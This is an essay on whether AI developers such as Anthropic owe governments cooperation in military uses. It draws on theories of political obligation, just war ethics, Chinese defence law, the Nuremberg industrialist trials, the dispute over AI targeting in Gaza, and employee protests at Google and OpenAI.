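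Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues ask in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* who decides what counts as lawful. The Pentagon reviews its own legal compliance, and the executive may claim, as it did over Venezuela, that Congress has no oversight of some uses of force. If the executive judges the legality of its own actions, its promise to use Claude only lawfully is a weaker limit than it sounds, and voters have less control over force than Luckey assumes. Dorsey and her colleagues want binding international rules, because they think neither one administration nor firms without democratic accountability should set the limits alone. Such rules would answer the question well, but they do not exist yet, and a developer has to decide what to sign in the meantime.

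### Uses that the law has not caught up with

Anthropic defended its limit on mass surveillance by arguing that the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. When these records sat in separate databases, they revealed little about most people because nobody had time to read them all. AI can combine them into a picture of each person's life.

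Will Thibeau, who directs the Claremont Institute's American Military Project and once worked at Palantir, takes the opposite view. In the Ukrainian-language article *Штучний інтелект не потребує нових законів* ("Artificial intelligence does not need new laws"), he argues that existing American law is enough to hold people responsible for how they use AI, and that companies should not substitute their own ethical rules for the decisions of elected authorities.

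Whether there is a democratic decision to respect depends on what the legislature has done. If Congress had debated AI surveillance and voted to allow it, Christiano's argument would give Anthropic a strong reason to treat the policy question as settled, though not to build the system itself. If Congress has never considered a use, its silence does not show that it finds the use acceptable. Government purchases of personal data fall between these two cases. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a warrant for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The practice stayed legal, but that is weak evidence of democratic approval because one chamber had voted to restrict it.

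Abiri, a law professor, thinks it is dangerous to let companies fill such gaps. He wants legislatures, treaties and the public to decide whether AI picks bombing targets, rather than leaving it to the "moral fortitude of a single CEO". He also argues that transparency is not legitimacy, since publishing a policy does not make a company accountable to the people the policy affects. This is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's limits as a substitute for law, but a weaker reason to remove them before a law exists. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon would have decided the question alone, perhaps in secret, and Congress might later have found the system too useful to dismantle. A supplier's limit leaves the question open, provided that the supplier accepts the eventual democratic decision. Mass surveillance could also damage the democratic process itself, because people who think the government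 is watching them are less free to organise against it.

A developer could also ask the public what limits to set. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to propose principles for an AI model. Abiri reports that the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half, and that the model trained on them showed less bias across nine social dimensions while performing equally well on language and reasoning tasks. He criticises the company for ignoring the experiment in its later, longer constitution for Claude. A similar exercise on military uses would not authorise a developer to govern, but it might catch some of the biases that Christiano describes.

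### What a maker knows and what it objects to

Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its two limits. It objected to autonomous weapons because today's models are unreliable, but it called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would still hold if Claude did the surveillance perfectly.

A developer that refuses because its system is unreliable is reporting what it knows about its product. A baker who knows that the flour is contaminated should say so, even though, as Leamer writes, nobody asks the baker who supplies the mess hall to approve the rules of engagement. By Raz's test, the army should listen because the baker is the better judge of the flour. The army can also check such reports by running its own tests. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and by its account the Pentagon did not accept.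 It has since disclosed limits to its safeguards and to human oversight in its prospectus for investors, as Overton (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s prospectus*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence. A developer that admits such things to investors should tell an army at least as much.

A maker that knows of a defect must disclose it, but the defect alone does not justify withholding the product from a buyer who accepts the risk. A test pilot, for example, may fly an aircraft that its designer calls risky. If the Pentagon had read Anthropic's warning and wanted Claude anyway, the company would have needed a further reason to refuse. The best reason is that much of the risk falls on civilians who never agreed to it. That is a moral judgement about how much danger to impose on others, so once the buyer knows the facts, even a refusal on grounds of reliability is partly a moral objection.

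Dorsey and her co-authors also think reliability is too low a bar, because using AI to choose human targets raises problems that better engineering will not remove. They add that people who work with systems they regard as more knowledgeable than themselves tend to exercise less moral judgement of their own, so a human check may protect less than it appears to.

Moral objections deserve a different response. A company has no special knowledge of how much privacy a democracy should give up for security, so its opinion on that should count for no more than anyone else's. It can justifiably refuse to do something for the Pentagon, but it should not expect the Pentagon to accept that nobody else may do it. Anthropic came close to refusing only for itself, since its objection concerned the use of its own model.

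### Warning and resisting

David Silver, a business ethicist at the University of British Columbia, nearly reverses the critics' argument. (He is not the Silver who wrote with Garofalo about competition as an excuse.) In his book *Corporations and Persons* and the Talking Points Memo article *Anthropic's Fight With the Pentagon* (2026), he argues that companies are responsible mainly to the democratic constitutional order, not to an administration. He concludes that they therefore have duties to resist autocratic demands and to warn the public.

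The duty to warn arises because companies often know things that citizens need to govern themselves. Silver's example is Facebook's internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health, which became public only because a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked it. Amodei has accepted a similar duty. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes him saying in May 2025 that the makers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", but complains that Anthropic was then seeking contracts with companies that would use AI to cut jobs.

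A duty to warn fits well with deference to democratic decisions, because a warning informs voters and leaves the decision to them. Even someone who thinks Anthropic should have signed the Pentagon's terms could want it to tell Congress what Claude makes possible. Staff with security clearances may not publish classified facts, but they can report them to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee.

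Silver also thinks that military AI threatens a safeguard of democracy, which is that soldiers can refuse to fire on fellow citizens. Would-be dictators have had to take that into account. Silver thinks Anthropic's limits partly meet this concern by keeping a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) reprints the article). Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to shoot peaceful protesters. But Abiri points out that this document does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the military. For those models, the safeguard depends on the contract and the human operator.

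The duty to resist is more demanding. Silver argues in UBC Magazine's *Businesses have a moral responsibility to stand up to autocrats* that everyone in a liberal democracy shares responsibility for defending its commitment to freedom and equality. He adds that each company that gives in to an autocrat makes resistance harder for universities, law firms and other companies. He would excuse firms whose resistance would be completely futile, but not powerful ones, and he suggests that companies stand together and use the courts. He notes that even Milton Friedman urged business leaders during the Cold War not to help society slide into "unfreedom".

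A reader of the article objected that companies recognise no duty except to make money. In a reply on the Talking Points Memo forum that appears to be his own, Silver answered that companies do sometimes act on moral duties, and that this cynicism makes it harder for business leaders to do so. Christiano raises the more troubling objection that a chief executive who dislikes an administration may mistake a policy for an attack on the constitution. A company can most safely act on the duty to resist when the evidence does not depend on its politics, as when officials ignore a statute or punish someone for criticising them. A judge found that officials had done both to Anthropic, though an appeals court rejected the charge of retaliation. The Pentagon's wish to use AI for autonomous weapons is not by itself evidence of autocracy, because a democratic government might want the same.

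### A country under attack

Christopher Heath Wellman starts from the duty of easy rescue. Most people think that someone who can easily save a drowning child must do so. Wellman argues that life without a state would be so dangerous that people have to rescue one another from it, and that they can do so only if nearly everyone obeys a single set of rules. Fair play requires each person to do their share by obeying too. This duty to obey has little bearing on a developer that has received no order. But the duty of rescue can also require help that no law demands, most clearly during an invasion.

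On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops entered Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian armed forces used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked Elon Musk for terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Musk's company SpaceX runs. SpaceX switched on the service within hours, and the first terminals arrived within days. Ukrainian hospitals, officials and soldiers came to depend on them.

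SpaceX plausibly had a duty of rescue in Ukraine, because the danger was grave, its help made a large difference, nobody else could provide it as quickly, and the company could afford it. Governments and donors also paid for many of the Starlink terminals. The duty weakened as the war went on, because no single firm has to pay for another country's defence indefinitely. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had contracted with SpaceX to provide the service. SpaceX is an American company and owed Ukraine no obedience, so its duty was to people in danger.

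Starlink is also a good example for critics of supplier power. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet there, because he feared escalation. The fleet had been firing missiles at Ukrainian cities, so the attack was arguably defensive. One executive had limited what an invaded democracy could do, and no comparable supplier existed. Musk later said he would have switched the service on if the American president had ordered it.

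The duty of rescue could even override an AI developer's usage restrictions. Suppose a neighbour invades Larkfield's country, and only Larkfield's software can spot incoming drones in time to shoot them down. Larkfield normally requires a human to confirm each target, but a human is too slow against a swarm. The duty probably requires Larkfield to supply the software at a fair price and to waive human confirmation for shooting down drones. It does not require a waiver for strikes on people, where a mistake would kill someone with the same claim to rescue. If several firms could supply the software, the government could reasonably choose which of them should.

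The United States was in no such position in February 2026. Nobody had invaded it, it was about to begin strikes on Iran, and other developers were willing to sell. The Pentagon could rightly object that armies have to prepare long before an emergency, since a country that waits for an invasion to buy its defences will lose. This justifies taxes, defence budgets and perhaps laws that require developers to sell. But preparing early also gives a government time to find another supplier or pass such a law, so one developer's refusal in peacetime rarely leaves anyone without rescue.

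## Illegitimate regimes, unjust wars and unlawful uses

The case for cooperation was clear in Ukraine in 2022, because an elected government was defending its people against an invasion. The case is more doubtful when the regime has no right to rule, when a legitimate state is fighting an unjust war, or when an army wants to use a system unlawfully. Critics of military AI often treat these defects as one, but any of them can occur without the others. Stalin's Soviet Union was a tyranny, but it had the right to fight off the German invasion of 1941. The Allies had a just cause in that war, but American soldiers still committed a crime when they shot dozens of prisoners at Biscari in Sicily in 1943.

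The three cases also have different consequences for a developer. If a regime has no right to rule, its subjects may have no duty to obey even its tax laws. If a legitimate state fights an unjust war, its subjects must still obey its tax laws, and only their duty to help with the war is in doubt. If an army misuses a system in a just war, the developer may have to stop that use while continuing to support the rest of the war effort.

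### What each theory demands of a state

Theories of political obligation set very different standards for a state. This comparison draws mainly on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Theory | What must be true of the state | If the state falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | It keeps order and protects its subjects | Injustice makes no difference; the duty ends only when the state can no longer protect people |
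| Gilbert | Its members are jointly committed to upholding it | The duty survives injustice and coercion, though morality may require people to break it |
| Locke (consent) | People have agreed to its rule | A conqueror gains no right to obedience, and people may overthrow a tyrant |
| Klosko (fair play) | It supplies goods that people need, at a worthwhile cost, and shares benefits and burdens fairly | Fairness no longer requires obedience |
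| Dworkin (membership) | It treats all its members with equal concern and respect | There is no genuine political community, so there is no duty |
| Horton (membership) | It provides order and security, and its members identify with it and acknowledge its authority | The duty lapses |
| Rawls (natural duty) | Its institutions are reasonably just | There is no duty to comply, but people should still help to create just institutions |
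| Christiano (natural duty) | It makes laws democratically and respects basic rights | It has no authority, and a majority vote cannot justify denying basic rights |
| Raz | Its directives help people to act on reasons they already have | Authority fails for some laws and some people but not for others |

Only Hobbes and Gilbert clearly hold that a duty to the state can survive serious injustice. Kant comes close, since he allowed subjects to complain about an unjust ruler but not to resist. But Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a subject whom the sovereign orders to fight may often refuse without injustice if he provides a capable substitute, unless the country needs everyone who can bear arms. By analogy, Larkfield, the hypothetical maker of video search software, could decline to write targeting code if it found the ministry an equally good supplier. On Gilbert's account, a developer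 could owe a tyrant its help, in her sense of owing, and still be right to refuse.

Horton also thinks duties to the state can lapse, but he makes them depend on order and loyalty rather than justice. A dictatorship with safe streets and a patriotic population might meet both conditions. Massimo Renzo, who defends duties of membership too, adds that members must have been able to give up their role if they wanted to. An oppressed minority who cannot leave would therefore have no such duties.

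A state can also meet a standard for some people and fail it for others. Suppose Larkfield's government provides good courts and schools for most citizens but persecutes the people of one region. Under Klosko's theory, the persecuted plainly have no duty to contribute, because they bear burdens without a fair share of the benefits. It is less clear that Larkfield's directors are released, since they live comfortably in the capital and still owe something to other taxpayers. But their duty to pay a fair share of the cost of roads and defence cannot include helping with the persecution.

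### A developer in China

Chinese developers make some of the world's strongest models, and Chinese law demands more of them than American law demands of Anthropic. The main text on intelligence is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Under Article 7, organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translation used in Tanner, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, 2017). Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand this support. Anyone who obstructs their work can face up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

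The reach of Article 7 is unclear. Tanner points out that the law defines neither "intelligence" nor "obstruction" and has no provision allowing anyone to decline to help. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, doubts that Article 7 was meant to make people gather or hand over information, and notes that it carries no penalty of its own. Even he thinks a company would struggle to resist a direct request. The law requires agencies to respect human rights and lets people report or sue officials who exceed their powers. But Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand while a complaint is pending, whereas Anthropic obtained a suspension from a judge within weeks.

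Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) requires enterprises to support national defence and fulfil their "national defense duties and tasks". Article 11 makes anyone who unlawfully refuses to do so legally responsible. Because these articles apply "in accordance with the law", a more specific rule or order, such as a mobilisation order, has to set the task. The articles alone do not oblige a developer to sell the army whatever it asks for. The National People's Congress also authorised the state to expropriate or requisition companies' property for mobilisation, in return for compensation.

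In August 2026 China's legislature revised its separate law on mobilisation. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), the new version has a provision on applying advanced technologies and took effect on 1 October. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, found that the April draft extended existing duties on stockpiling and priority supply to data and software. She gives Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot released in July, as an example of a model the state could mobilise. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update* (2026), the government could probably use the revised law without being at war. The update also describes the power to expropriate property as new, although the 2020 defence law already allowed it.

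Suppose the Chinese and American governments each order a developer to reserve computing capacity for the air force, and both orders are valid under domestic law, so both developers are legally obliged to comply. Hobbes would say that both also have a political obligation, because both states keep order. Horton would probably agree if most Chinese people identify with their state. On Christiano's theory, only the American developer has a duty to obey. Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* describes China's congress as a rubber stamp for the Communist Party and its courts as lacking meaningful independence. Rawls and Dworkin would very likely reach the same conclusion as Christiano, since China jails peaceful critics. Klosko's theory is harder to apply, because China supplies security and infrastructure effectively but places unfair burdens on groups such as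 the Uyghurs.

Raz would look at the order itself. If the air force needed the capacity to coordinate flood relief, both developers should probably follow the plan, since relief goes badly when each company makes its own. If an agency wanted a model to identify who wrote anonymous political posts, neither government would have authority, because nobody has a reason to help with that.

An American and a Chinese developer have the same political obligation only on theories that require little of a state before it is owed obedience, but they have the same natural duties. A Chinese developer with no duty to obey may still have good reason to follow safety laws, and to help protect Shanghai if missiles are falling on it. It also has the same reason as an American one not to help imprison innocent people. If it gives in, fear may excuse it, particularly when officials threaten staff with detention.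 Some advocates of military work argue that American firms must help the Pentagon because Chinese firms have no choice about helping their army. That may show that the danger is serious, but coercion in China does not give American firms a duty to obey their own government.

### When a legitimate state fights an unjust war

Most modern debate about serving in unjust wars starts from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which holds political leaders responsible for the decision to fight and soldiers responsible only for how they fight. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar 2017) summarises its rules. Soldiers may target only combatants, and any unintended harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military objective. Soldiers who follow these rules fight permissibly, whatever their side's aims, so on this view a German conscript who followed them in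 1940 did nothing wrong.

Jeff McMahan, Walzer's leading critic, thinks the conscript did do wrong, because he killed people who were defending themselves against an unjust attack. A bank robber cannot claim self-defence when he shoots a guard who has drawn a gun. McMahan accepts that many soldiers have excuses, such as fear or ignorance, but in passages that the Open University quotes, he objects that an excuse does not make the fighting permissible. He adds that Walzer's doctrine protects even soldiers who correctly believe that their war is unjust, and they cannot plead ignorance. *War* (2012), a handbook chapter, cites the sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who held that soldiers must not fight in a clearly unjust war even when a legitimate ruler orders them to.

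Walzer's argument applies poorly to suppliers. He is lenient towards soldiers partly because states conscript them and because soldiers on both sides threaten one another. Larkfield's directors face no such threat, and they can spend weeks with their lawyers before signing a contract. Walzer does treat munitions workers somewhat like soldiers, in that he thinks an enemy may bomb them in their factories but may not target workers who make the soldiers' food. But this distinction is about whom the enemy may attack, and it does not entitle the factory's owners to ignore what the war is for. On McMahan's view, a company that knowingly supplies targeting software for an unjust war contributes to wrongful killing and has weaker excuses than a conscript. A company that supplies the same army with payroll software contributes much less.

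Lazar offers a different defence of some soldiers on the unjust side, which *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”* examines. He argues that people have special duties to protect those close to them, and that these can sometimes outweigh the duty not to kill someone who has done nothing to lose his right to life. An engineer whose sister is serving in an unjust war might use this argument to justify working on armour for her vehicle. It would be much harder to justify software for attacking towns this way, and a company could not make the argument on its own behalf because it has no personal relationships of this kind.

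### Estlund's argument for following orders

David Estlund argued in 2007 that soldiers sometimes ought to obey an order to fight in an unjust war. He compares them with a jailer who privately thinks a prisoner is innocent. If a fair trial convicted the prisoner, the jailer should normally carry out the sentence, because fair trials judge guilt better than jailers do and could not work if jailers were free to overrule them. Similarly, when a democracy has seriously examined whether a war is just, a soldier should not substitute his own judgment for its conclusion. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* gives Estlund's two conditions. The soldiers must be citizens of a democratic state whose laws and policies tend to track what ought to be done, and the order must result from an honest mistake about the war's justice.

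A government that lies to its legislature to start a war fails the second condition. Soldiers therefore have to form some view of how their government decided to go to war, and Lefkowitz (2010) argues that Estlund's theory leaves individuals room to judge whether their wars are just.

The comparison with the jailer has a serious weakness. The prisoner lives under the court that convicted him, but people in an invaded country never had a vote in the democracy that attacked them. It is hard to see how a foreign legislature's honest mistake could take away their right not to be killed. Renzo (2025) treats this as one of the features that make such orders difficult. In *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, Renzo (2018) argues that members of a legitimate state acting in good faith acquire a pro tanto duty to obey an order to fight, but that this duty may be overridden if the war is unjust. This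 seems the best of these views because it explains why a soldier should not desert over every doubt, without making the victims' rights depend on someone else's vote.

Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, replies to Renzo that unjust wars can be "projects whose terrible success all should earnestly hope for". For example, a state might invade a neighbour without sufficient cause, and its troops might then be the only force able to prevent the massacre of a minority. In such a war it may be better if soldiers obey their commanders. But a developer's reason to help would then come from the consequences of defeat, so it would apply equally to a foreign supplier who owed the government nothing.

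Estlund's argument can apply to developers only when they receive orders. If Congress authorised a war after an open debate, and the government then validly ordered Larkfield to supply the war effort, directors who thought the war mistaken would have some reason to comply. But a firm that merely declines a contract does not undo the legislature's decision in the way that a jailer who frees a prisoner undoes the court's. The argument is also weaker when the executive starts a war alone, because no wider body has examined whether the war is just.

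Christopher Kutz separates several questions about a soldier who obeyed an order to fight in an unjust war: whether he was rationally justified, whether he had a moral obligation to obey, whether he is culpable, and whether a court may punish him. These questions can have different answers for suppliers too. Larkfield's directors might do wrong by arming their state for an unjust war, yet deserve little blame because their government deceived them, and have committed no crime.

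### The trials of German industrialists

After the Second World War, Allied courts had to decide when supplying a criminal state made a businessman a criminal. The American tribunals at Nuremberg applied Control Council Law No. 10, under which a government's order did not excuse a crime but could lead to a lighter sentence.

| Trial | Main charges | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B suppliers (British court, Hamburg, 1946) | Supplying poison gas for killing Allied nationals in concentration camps, knowing its purpose | The court convicted two of three defendants and sentenced them to death |
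| IG Farben, a chemical company (American tribunal, 1947–48) | Aggressive war, plunder, slave labour and mass murder, conspiracy | The tribunal convicted 13 of 23 defendants of plunder, slave labour or both, with sentences of up to eight years |
| Krupp, a steel and arms maker (American tribunal, 1947–48) | Aggressive war, plunder, forced labour, conspiracy | The tribunal convicted 11 of 12 defendants of forced labour, six of them also of plunder, with sentences of up to twelve years |

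Zyklon B was a legal pesticide, and armies needed it to kill lice. Bruno Tesch's firm sold it to the SS, which used it to murder people at Auschwitz. The case against Tesch therefore depended on what he knew. A former bookkeeper testified to having read a report in the firm's files in which Tesch recommended using the gas on human beings. Tesch's lawyer argued in mitigation that the SS had pressured Tesch and would have got what it wanted some other way, but the court sentenced Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician with no influence over the sales.

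IG Farben owned part of Degesch, the company that controlled Zyklon B, and three of the IG Farben defendants sat on Degesch's supervisory board. The tribunal acquitted them of involvement in the gassings because the prosecution had not proved that they knew the gas was being used to kill people. It held that large deliveries did not prove this, because the camps were crowded and infested with lice.

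The American tribunals that tried Krupp and IG Farben executives acquitted every defendant of waging aggressive war, although Krupp had made guns for Hitler's army and IG Farben had made its synthetic fuel and rubber. The IG Farben judges found that the defendants had taken part as "followers and not leaders", and worried that a lower standard would make criminals of much of the German population. The tribunals punished industrialists for acts that would have been crimes in a just war too, such as working prisoners to death, and the acquittals do not show that it was morally acceptable to arm Hitler.

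The defendants also pleaded that the state had left them no choice. The IG Farben tribunal held that an order could excuse a crime only if it deprived the person of "a moral choice". It accepted this defence from some managers who had used forced labourers because the government imposed production quotas on them. It rejected the defence from managers who had taken the initiative, notably in building a rubber plant beside Auschwitz with prisoners' labour. The Krupp judges found that the firm had wanted forced labour. They also found that if the defendants had refused to use it, Alfried Krupp would probably have lost control of his plant and his managers would have lost their jobs, but they did not consider these losses enough to excuse the crime. By that standard, a threat like Hegseth's to cut off a company's customers might excuse the company for signing a bad contract, but not for taking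 part in a war crime.

Courts have since applied similar reasoning to other suppliers. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq thousands of tonnes of chemicals, including an ingredient of mustard gas that also has peaceful uses. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to fifteen years, which higher courts later increased. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent.

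A general-purpose AI model resembles these chemicals because almost all its uses are harmless. Selling one to an army does not make the developer complicit in everything the army does. But suppose Larkfield sells its software for a just defensive war and then learns that one unit is using it to find and attack ambulances. An "any lawful use" clause does not permit this, and neither the justice of the war nor an officer's order would excuse Larkfield for continuing to help. It should report the attacks and stop supporting that unit. It could still help the rest of the army shoot down missiles.

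### The dispute over Gaza

Technology firms have faced a similar accusation over the war in Gaza. After Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel began a campaign that has killed more than 70,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry. Its army used the systems Lavender, which reportedly marked people as suspected militants, and Gospel, which recommended buildings to strike. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that such systems have automated mass killing and that engineers and defence contractors are complicit in it. He thinks the systems divide responsibility among designers, data engineers, officers and politicians, so that nobody is fully responsible for a decision to kill and a state can blame civilian deaths on the algorithm.

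Israel denies committing genocide and says it is fighting Hamas, which operates among civilians. Its army describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says human analysts decide whether a target is legitimate. Google has said that Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, is not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that Israel's military had used its products to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. That September, it cut off some services to a unit of the defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

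Radeljić's case against the industry is too broad. His list of systems that reportedly automate targeting includes Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets aimed at Israeli towns. Helping to build it is very different from helping to choose which houses to bomb. He also calls AI an "active participant" in atrocity, which makes it easier to blame the algorithm, though he objects to doing so. The official reply is also inadequate. Intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine *+972* that they often spent about twenty seconds on a target that Lavender had marked, and a check that brief may be a formality.

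Critics of Israel often combine the claims that it has no right to rule Palestinians, that the war is unjust and that particular strikes are crimes. A developer can act on one of these claims without settling the others. Someone who thinks Israel had a just cause after 7 October can still conclude that some strikes were unlawful, and a firm that knew its system was guiding those strikes would share responsibility if it carried on. A firm that only provided email to Israel's defence ministry would have a much better argument that it was not responsible. South Africa's genocide case against Israel is still before the International Court of Justice, but helping to commit a war crime is wrong whether or not the court finds genocide.

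### Judging without the classified facts

Developers usually know less than the government about why it is fighting and what its forces are doing. Anthropic, for example, could not read the prompts that Pentagon users gave Claude. Raz's theory gives authority to whoever judges better, which would favor deferring to the government if its extra information reliably led to better judgment. But secret information can be wrong, and officials can misuse it. In 2003 the American and British governments cited intelligence about Iraq's banned weapons to justify an invasion, and inspectors later found no stockpiles.

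McMahan (2007) argues in *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants* that soldiers' limited knowledge generally favours refusal over obedience, because of the moral risk of fighting. Whether a similar argument works for suppliers depends on how likely the war is to be just and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that helping an unjust war would be three times as bad as failing to help a just one. If *p* is the probability that the war is just, supplying is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 3 × (1 − *p*), so the developer would need to be more than 75 percent confident that the war is just. For a system that can only shoot down incoming missiles, wrongly supplying it might be half as bad as wrongly withholding it, and the developer would need to be only about 33 percent confident.

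The weights are guesses, but the example shows why a developer might reasonably supply a government with air defence while refusing to supply bombing software. If an equally good rival would take the contract anyway, refusing changes little on the battlefield, and the calculation matters less. Someone who thinks taking part in wrongful killing is bad in itself then has a stronger reason to refuse.

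A developer can also use public evidence to check whether the legislature authorised the war, whether the government's stated reasons have held up, and whether allies with their own intelligence agree. It can look at how the armed forces have handled earlier mistakes, especially whether they investigate civilian deaths and publish what they find. Armed forces with a bad record on this deserve less trust when they ask a supplier to rely on their secret judgement.

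Ignorance is a weaker excuse if the developer chose not to know. The three IG Farben defendants on Degesch's board escaped conviction over the gassings because prosecutors could not prove what they knew, but a supplier that avoids asking questions in order to have the same defence has already acted badly. Larkfield could ask for a contract that requires the ministry to report suspected unlawful uses and to keep records that an independent inspector with a security clearance can examine. If the ministry refuses any such check, its refusal gives Larkfield some evidence about the ministry, even without access to classified documents.

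## Engineers and other employees who refuse military work

A company that supplies an army needs people to do the work, and some of its engineers may think the work is wrong. An engineer may have duties to her state, her employer and the people her system could harm, and sometimes she cannot fulfil all of them.

### Whether a company's duty passes to its staff

Suppose the government validly orders Larkfield, a hypothetical maker of video search software, to adapt its product for armed drones, and the company has a moral duty to obey. It does not follow that Nadia, one of its engineers, owes the state her labour. If an orchestra promises a hall a concert and a cellist resigns in good time, the orchestra has to find a replacement, but the cellist has broken no promise to the hall. Nadia's duty to do her part likewise comes from her job, and she owes it to Larkfield. If she quits, the company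 still has its duty, but she no longer has to help fulfil it. An order under a law like the Defense Production Act would not oblige her to stay.

People who deny that companies have duties may object that an order to Larkfield binds whoever can carry it out, and that may include Nadia. But the executives can obey by giving the work to someone else. As long as they can, the order gives her a reason not to obstruct them, but much less reason to write the code herself.

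How an engineer quits also matters. If she alone understands the software that guides the country's air defences, leaving overnight could get people killed, so she should give notice and train a successor. Quitting also does not end duties that don't depend on her job. If citizens have a duty to obey the law, a law conscripting engineers would still bind her after she quits. Her code may also stay in use, so if she knows that it misidentifies farmers as soldiers, she should tell the company before she leaves, and perhaps the ministry too.

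### The engineer and the conscript

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls defined civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or government policy. People who engage in it act openly and accept the legal penalty, which helps convince the majority that they are sincere. Conscientious refusal, for Rawls, means disobeying a fairly direct legal order on grounds of conscience. The refuser need not aim to persuade anyone, and may have religious reasons that most citizens do not share. One of Rawls's examples is a pacifist who will not serve in the army.

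Few employees who object to military AI engage in civil disobedience or conscientious refusal in Rawls's strict sense. No law requires an engineer to join a project, so when she declines she defies a manager, and signing a letter to the chief executive is legal. A sit-in comes closer to civil disobedience because it may be trespass, although its immediate target is a company. Michael Walzer thought workers were sometimes justified in doing this. In *Obligations* (1970), he discussed the strikers who occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, in 1936 and 1937, and argued that a large company governs its workers without giving them the say that citizens have in a democracy.

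Selective objection means refusing to serve in a particular war but not in all wars. The US Supreme Court considered it in *Gillette v. United States* (1971). The draft law exempted men who conscientiously opposed "participation in war in any form". Guy Gillette was willing to defend the United States but not to fight in Vietnam. Louis Negre, whose case the court decided at the same time, was a Catholic who believed he had to distinguish just wars from unjust ones. The court ruled against both men, eight to one. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that an objection to a particular war may be political and may change with events, and that officials judging such claims might treat people inconsistently.

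These are reasons for caution about legal exemptions, but they do not show that selective objectors are wrong. Anyone who thinks that some wars are just and others unjust should be willing to fight in only the just ones. Walzer was sympathetic to people who refuse the state on principle. He argued that they are often honoring commitments to a smaller group, such as a church or a political movement, and that these commitments can justify disobedience if it does not endanger the society's survival or its citizens' lives.

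Marshall's worries hardly apply to an engineer, because she can leave without an exemption and no official has to judge her sincerity. She can also object to a particular use of a system rather than to a war. Turner, the researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, wanted contract terms that would have allowed missile defence but not targeting without human control. A conscript cannot choose his duties like that, and he cannot quit. American law punishes draft refusal with up to five years in prison, whereas an engineer normally risks her salary. She therefore needs less justification than he does for refusing, and has less excuse for doing work she thinks is wrong. An engineer whose visa depends on her job is somewhere between the two.

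### From Project Maven to Google's classified deal

Google's staff won the first big dispute of this kind. Under Project Maven, the company supplied the Pentagon with AI that analysed drone video. In April 2018 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". Roughly 4,000 signed, according to The Next Web. About a dozen resigned, and nine engineers refused to build a security feature that would have helped Google win classified contracts. In June Google said it would let the Maven contract expire. It then published principles that ruled out weapons meant mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. In October it dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

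Later protests achieved less. In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California over Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. Police arrested nine of them, and Google dismissed about 50 people. In May nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of the laboratory's staff, signed a letter asking Google to stop supplying armed forces. In August some of them told TIME they had received no meaningful reply. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges from its principles, so protesters could no longer hold the company to those pledges.

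The Anthropic dispute set off a new round of employee protest. On 27 February 2026, the day of the Pentagon's deadline, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter asked both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. According to the letter, quoted in Reece (2026), the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, which could work only if neither knew where the other stood. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that almost 400 of the first 450 signatories worked at Google.

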